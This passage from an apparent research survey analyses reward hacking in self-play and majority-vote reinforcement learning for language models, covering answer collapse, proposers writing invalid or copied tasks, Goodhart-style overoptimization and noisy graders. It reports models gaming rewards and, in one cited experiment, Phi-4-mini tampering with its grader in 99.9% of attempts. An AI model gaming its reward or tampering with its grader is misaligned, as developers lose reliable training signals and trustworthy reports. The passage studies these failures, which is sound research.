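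The document check does not show that the known answer is the only correct one. Suppose a question has two equally good answers and the solver gives each half of the time. The question passes the single test about half of the time, and the solver then gets no reward whenever it gives the other correct answer. The proposer still earns about 0.5. An outside answer prevents a popular mistake from becoming the label, but training can still penalize a correct response when the question is ambiguous.

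Lu and colleagues also found that training only the solver worked less well than training both roles, with an average score of 44.2 over all seven tests compared with 49.5. The solver soon succeeded on about 90% of the fixed proposer's questions, and its accuracy on two separate tests rose and then fell. As in the Lean experiments, a fixed proposer could not game its reward, but it ran out of useful tasks.

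### A few thousand human examples

R-Few, a system by Yu and colleagues, keeps R-Zero's vote but adds human examples from WebInstruct, a set of about 232,000 questions and answers collected from the web. One version uses 1% of the set (about 2,300 examples), and the other uses 5% (about 11,600).

The proposer sees zero to five of these examples each time it writes a question. Its reward works as in R-Zero. The solver trains on both human and self-written questions, with extra weight on the human ones. The pseudo-labels for the self-written questions still come from a majority vote, so R-Few tests the effect of human guidance more than that of outside answers.

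Yu and colleagues compared the variety of the questions written under R-Zero and R-Few during training, measured by the number of different two-word sequences. Under R-Zero, the number fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps and then rose again. But the questions were also getting much longer, and a longer question contains more different two-word sequences even if its content is no more varied. Under R-Few, variety and length stayed stable.

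R-Zero's longer questions were also harder for the solver, which Yu and colleagues interpret as another form of reward hacking. But they measured difficulty by checking the solver's answers against Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so invalid questions would also look difficult, as in the earlier audits.

These are the average scores for two Qwen3 models on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
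|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of the examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of the examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, trained on the full set | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The human examples helped both models, and the larger model slightly outscored one trained on the full set. The comparison does not show whether they helped by improving the proposer's questions or by giving the solver correct answers to learn from. Training one model on the same small set without self-play, and another with the examples only in the proposer's prompt, would separate these effects.

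*WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer comparison between votes and outside answers. It tests R-Zero against two systems, SPICE and WIST, that also reward the proposer most when the solver succeeds half of the time. In both, the proposer writes each question and its answer from a document that the solver cannot see. SPICE draws on a fixed collection of documents, while WIST searches the web. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 33.3 before training, 40.6 with R-Zero, 41.8 with SPICE and 43.1 with WIST. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 42.1 before training, then 45.5, 46.0 and 46.7 with the same three systems.

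Documents improved results over R-Zero by only 0.5 to 2.5 points on these two models. Some of this gain may come from the new facts that documents introduce rather than from better labels. Scores from fairly short runs may understate the difference, since R-Zero's worst decline came later.

### What outside answers fix

The experiments suggest that some defects come from grading by agreement, while others come from the way the proposer earns its reward:

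| Defect | When votes supply the answers | When the answers come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| A common mistake becomes the label | Training reinforces it | A sound checker rejects it |
| The question has no answer | It can earn a high reward and enter training | Lean gives it no reward, but a search system needs a separate check |
| The task repeats an old one | R-Zero's proposer reworded old questions | *CompassPlay*'s proposer renamed old theorems |
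| The task is hard for an irrelevant reason | R-Zero's questions became very long | Lean theorems acquired many claims joined by "or" |

The second row depends on the kind of outside answer. In Lean, one check covers both the task and the solution, because a false theorem has no valid proof. In the search system, the answer may be a real person's name even though the question describes someone else or no one. The same mismatch appeared in Chauhan and colleagues' experiments.

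Outside answers can't prevent the gaming in the last two rows, because copied and contrived tasks can have correct solutions. The proposer's reward has to distinguish these tasks from useful ones, or another filter has to remove them. So far, each remedy has relied on another proxy, such as a model's quality rating or a count of overlapping words.

Gaming a difficulty reward seems mainly to waste training, while gaming a consensus reward seems able to make the solver worse as well. In Lean, the solver kept proving new targets after the proposer started writing mostly contrived theorems, though somewhat more slowly than with the Guide. In the longest R-Zero run, by contrast, the solver ended well below its starting score.

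The comparison is imperfect because the models, tasks and algorithms all differed. *Survive or Collapse* made a better-controlled comparison in a small invented language, and there too only the solvers rewarded for agreement fell below their starting accuracy. A similar experiment in Lean could keep the proposer and its difficulty reward the same, and replace only the compiler's check of each proof with a majority vote of the solver's own judgments.

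## How these cases compare with other exploited rewards

The cases so far differ in what earned the reward and in how well researchers documented the result. In this table, "controlled experiment" means that researchers changed part of the training and compared the outcomes, "audit" means that a stronger model classified the tasks, and "description" means that researchers described the result without giving counts.

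| What earned the reward | What the model produced | Where it happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among final answers | The answer 1 to every question | SRT on DAPO, 7 billion parameters | Controlled experiment |
| Agreement among final answers | Often correct reasoning, then the answer 0 | SeRL without agreement limits, 3 billion | Controlled experiment |
| Agreement on a small, repeated set of questions | The same wrong answer each time to some of them | Test-time training on AIME 2024, 7 billion | Controlled experiment |
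| Agreement, with no check on the tasks | Unanimous wrong outputs for programs | *Survive or Collapse*, 4 billion | Controlled experiment |
| An even split of the solver's votes | Invalid questions | R-Zero, 4 billion | Audit, and an experiment with repaired questions |
| An even split and little word overlap | Old questions in new words | R-Zero, 4 billion | Audit |
| Agreement among a verifier's own verdicts | Approval of every answer | SPELL | Description, and a milder loss in a controlled experiment |
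| Probably a high success rate | Trivial questions about one document | SPELL | Description |
| Any fragment of the reference answer | Phrases such as "The answer is" | SPELL | Description |
| A low score for the solver | Meaningless requests | Language self-play, 3 billion | Description |
| Theorems that are hard but provable | Many claims joined by "or" | Self-Guided Self-Play, 7 billion | Controlled experiment |
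| Theorems that affect the solver like an old one | Copies with new names | *CompassPlay* in Lean | Controlled experiment |

The strongest evidence is of solvers settling on one answer. The evidence that proposers write trivial questions is weak, although doing so is the most obvious way for them to earn a reward for agreement.

Graders outside the model can lead to similar outputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that score answers during training. One language-model judge tended to approve responses that opened with a stock phrase, and a model trained against it produced only the words "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of its outputs. With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Those models had to produce something that their judge accepted by mistake. But when the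 reward comes from a vote among a model's own answers, the model can earn the full reward with any answer, as long as it gives that answer every time.

### Why a proxy can help first and hurt later

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the usual rise and fall geometrically. They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates give how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a shape with flat faces. A reward corresponds to the direction in this space in which its average rises fastest.

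If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, training on the proxy from inside the shape at first raises both. When the path reaches a face, it has to follow the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction can lower the true reward.

Suppose a policy has two coordinates, x and y. Neither can be negative, and 2x + y cannot exceed 6. The true reward is x and the proxy is x + y, so their directions are 45 degrees apart. Training takes the steepest available path:

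| Stage | x | y | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Path reaches a face | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| End | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The proxy gains 2 in each stage, but the second stage covers about three times the distance. Karwowski and colleagues base a stopping rule on this slowdown. If developers know the largest possible angle between the two rewards, they can stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below the proxy's magnitude times the sine of that angle. In this example, the limit is 1. The gain per unit of distance is 1.41 before the turn and 0.45 after it, so the rule stops training at the turn, which is the best point on the path.

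In simulations of small grids, trees and random decision problems, the true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but because it was conservative, it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

### The same curve with learned reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already measured this rise and fall in language models trained against reward models. To avoid the cost of human judgments, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices. They then trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy.

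The gold score rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the results:

R = d(α − β log d)

R is the change in the gold score, and d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. By this formula, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The gold score declined less when the proxy was larger or was trained on more comparisons.

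*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fitted models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stage at which the true reward falls as the proxy reward rises. The SRT collapse meets this definition, but test-time training on AIME 2024 does not, because accuracy there levelled off without falling.

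### How a vote departs from these accounts

Accuracy followed the same overall pattern in SRT and in the longer runs of He and colleagues, rising and then falling while the consensus reward kept growing. On a single question, though, a vote behaves differently from the proxies that Karwowski and colleagues studied.

Suppose a question has three possible answers. The model's possible policies form a triangle, and at each corner the model always gives one of the three answers. The true reward always moves the policy towards the correct answer's corner, while the consensus reward moves it towards the corner of the answer that is currently most common. Under the consensus reward, accuracy on that question therefore rises until the end of training if the most common answer is right and falls from the first update if it is wrong, but it never rises and then falls.

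The familiar rise and fall in accuracy must therefore come from training one set of parameters on many questions. Early gains on some questions can outweigh losses on others until the model starts giving the same answer, such as 1, regardless of the question. Freezing the pseudo-labels fixes which answer is rewarded for each question, so the vote becomes an ordinary proxy for correctness. SRT training became much more stable with frozen labels.

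SRT's accuracy collapsed suddenly during training, while Gao and colleagues' formula describes a gradual decline as a model moves further from its starting point. SRT's divergence from its starting model jumped at the same time as its accuracy fell, so the fall might be more gradual if plotted against distance from that model.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

Training can tolerate a fairly high rate of random grading errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on simple Python problems with tests. They randomly chose groups of attempts at the same problem and reversed every test result in those groups. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the best score stayed within 2 points of error-free training with up to 15% of groups reversed.

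Plesner and colleagues also averaged two late evaluations. The average was within 1 point of the error-free result at noise rates up to 20% and about 2 points below it at 30%, but the true losses could be larger because they had only a few runs at each rate. Performance dropped substantially at 40%.

The arithmetic of GRPO helps explain this tolerance. Reversing every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average update is 1 − 2p times the error-free one, before some further adjustments. At 15%, the average update keeps its direction and 70% of its size. Reversing the rewards of 10% of individual attempts did more damage, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, compared with 0.891 when the rewards of 10% of whole groups were reversed.

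Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a threshold for how much error training can tolerate. They use *Youden's index*, J, which is the share of correct answers that earn the reward minus the share of incorrect answers that earn it. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that ignores correctness has a J of 0. If p is the probability of an incorrect answer to a question, it changes at the rate

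−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative, so it determines the direction. When J is above zero, errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. When J is below zero, incorrect answers take over. Python experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, changed direction at the predicted point.

Training can collapse even above this threshold. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning.

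### A vote repeats the model's own mistakes

For a vote on a single question, J is 1 if the leading answer is right, because the vote rewards every correct attempt and no incorrect ones. If the leading answer is wrong, no correct attempt is rewarded, and J is negative, with a size equal to the share of incorrect attempts that gave the leading answer.

In the earlier example, a wrong answer had 40% of the probability, the correct one had 30%, and other wrong answers shared the rest. The vote rewards 40 of every 70 incorrect attempts, so J is −0.57. It falls to −0.91 after three updates that each double the odds of the leading wrong answer. Voting repeats the same error whenever that question comes up, unlike random grading errors, which affect different questions each time. Plesner and colleagues redrew their errors each time a question came up again, and they caution that their experiments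 do not cover persistent blind spots.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested such blind spots in a fixed grader. Gupta and Joshi report that true accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", and levelled off at 64.3% when it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly". Neither the overall error rate nor J reliably predicted the outcome.

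Persistent mistakes do not always cause a collapse. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training a model on its own answers after checking that they were wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered performance by 1.5 points on average when 10% of labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. These labels stayed the same during training, and the drop was much smaller than in the SRT collapse. This suggests that a collapse depends on labels that change with the model, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

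Mistakes can also be correlated across questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* found that uncorrelated mistakes largely cancel out. Even then, accuracy on individual questions can still fall. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models trained without labels in which 21.6% of problems were lost and only 0.7% newly learned, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

An outside grader can therefore be useful even if it is often wrong, provided that it makes different mistakes from the model. In one surveyed study, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a tool-using grader accepted were correct. Weighting votes by its judgments still beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Polling more language models may help less than expected, because in another study, nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

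### The reward changes as the model learns

Rad and colleagues note that a grader's error rates may drift if the grader changes along with the model. A vote does this by design, as the earlier example of 100 questions illustrates. The leading answer starts at 40% on every question and is right on 60 of them, and each update doubles its odds. The table pools all the attempts:

| Stage | Correct attempts rewarded | Incorrect attempts rewarded | J |
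|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67% | 25% | 0.42 |
| After three updates | 94% | 73% | 0.21 |
| As all answers become unanimous | Approaches 100% | Approaches 100% | Approaches 0 |

The vote is informative at first but eventually approves everything. The pooled J is only a rough guide, because Rad and colleagues' equation applies to one question at a time, but measurements from real training show the same trend. In a majority-vote run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of attempts given the right reward fell from about 80% to 48% in about 260 steps, while the consensus reward kept rising.

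A fixed reward can be easier to exploit than a changing one. In one experiment in the survey, the reward was based on a model's confidence in its answers. When a frozen copy of the model supplied the confidence score, the model being trained exploited it at around step 100. When the model being trained supplied the score itself, it did not exploit the reward during the experiment's 150 steps, although similar rewards collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

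### The proposer also changes the error rate

In the theories of Rad, Karwowski and their colleagues, the task is fixed, but a proposer can change how reliable a vote is by changing which questions the solver receives.

In the example of 100 questions, J is 0.42 when the leading answer is wrong on 40 of them. If the share of such questions rises to two-thirds, J falls to zero, even if the solver's answers to each kind of question stay the same. R-Zero's reward can push the proposer toward writing more of these questions, because accuracy tends to fall as agreement falls. Invalid questions lower J further because they have no correct answer, so every reward they produce is a mistake.

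The two-thirds threshold depends on how much the wrong answers vary. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one test-time training run, only 37% of pseudo-labels but 92% of individual rewards were correct, because of the "lucky hits" described earlier. So low pseudo-label accuracy, as in the audits of R-Zero, does not by itself show that training has become harmful.

Yang and colleagues warn in their survey that a model, its task generator and its grader may adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stagnates or declines. Something similar can happen when a model can edit the program that grades it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Phi-4-mini learned to tamper with its grader in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the programming problems. A proposer has less freedom because it can't edit the vote, but it can learn to write questions on which the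 vote is unreliable.

### Why a divergence penalty may not prevent exploitation

Developers often penalize a model for diverging from the behaviour for which its reward was reasonably accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail when the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extremely large errors are not very rare. Once in 1,000 attempts, for example, a model might produce a response that mistakenly receives a reward of 1,000. This raises its average reward by about 1 but barely changes its overall behaviour, so the penalty stays small.

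A consensus reward cannot exceed 1, so it avoids this problem. But to prove that the penalty can work for milder errors, Kwa and colleagues assume that the errors are independent of a response's true value. Without that assumption, training can go wrong even when the errors average zero. In one of their examples, the errors are large for mediocre responses and absent for very good and very bad ones, so the highest rewards go mostly to mediocre responses that happened to get a large positive error.

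A vote's errors depend about as strongly as possible on whether the answer is right, because the reward can be too high only for wrong answers and too low only for right ones. Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested, so they suspect that dependent errors explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

A small calculation shows what the penalty does to a vote. If the base model gives an answer with probability q, giving it every time requires a divergence of at least ln(1/q). The table uses the earlier question and the penalty coefficient of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, and assumes that the base model answers 1 in 2% of attempts:

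| Answer given every time | Share before training | Divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading answer, which is wrong | 40% | 0.92 | 0.963 |
| The correct answer | 30% | 1.20 | 0.952 |
| The answer 1 | 2% | 3.91 | 0.844 |

Without training, the model would score 0.40. The penalty makes always answering 1 less rewarding than giving either the correct answer or the wrong answer that was already most popular, but it also slightly favours that wrong answer over the correct one. Raising the coefficient to 0.16 would push the score for always answering 1 below 0.40, while the popular wrong answer would still score 0.85. A stronger penalty can therefore discourage the model from collapsing to a constant answer without correcting a wrong answer that was already popular.

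The experiments also give little reason to rely on the penalty. In Gao and colleagues' study, it had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Performance still got worse in nearly every run when He and colleagues varied the penalty.

### What "gaming" does and does not imply

Calling a behaviour gaming does not mean that the model knows how the reward works or is trying to exploit it. Rad and colleagues point out that updates of the kind GRPO makes resemble *replicator dynamics*, a simple model of natural selection:

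rate of change of pᵢ = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Here pᵢ is the probability of a type of response, fᵢ is its fitness (how strongly the reward favours it), and f̄ is the average fitness. Responses with above-average fitness become more common, whether or not the model has learned why they score well. The attempts in a vote can also agree without coordination. The solver produces each one without access to the others, and they agree because they come from the same parameters.

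If selection explains the gaming, the gaming should depend on which responses the model already produces. Experiments in which certain words triggered a false reward fit this prediction. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage depended on the product of how often the model initially used the trigger and the advantage the trigger gave. A model that understood the rule could in principle adopt even a rare trigger immediately.

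Some evidence suggests that models can represent a shortcut internally. In the Phi-4-mini experiment, researchers used pairs of contrasting sentences to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracked its tampering during training. When they reduced the advantage of attempts in which this pattern was strong, tampering fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. The pattern does not establish that the model intended to cheat, and this model had an unusually direct way to do so.

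The experiments in the table at the start of this section did not test for anything similar. Their results could arise whether or not the model understands its reward. Researchers could look for a comparable pattern before a collapse under a consensus reward and check whether it distinguishes the answers that later become most common from ordinary mistakes.
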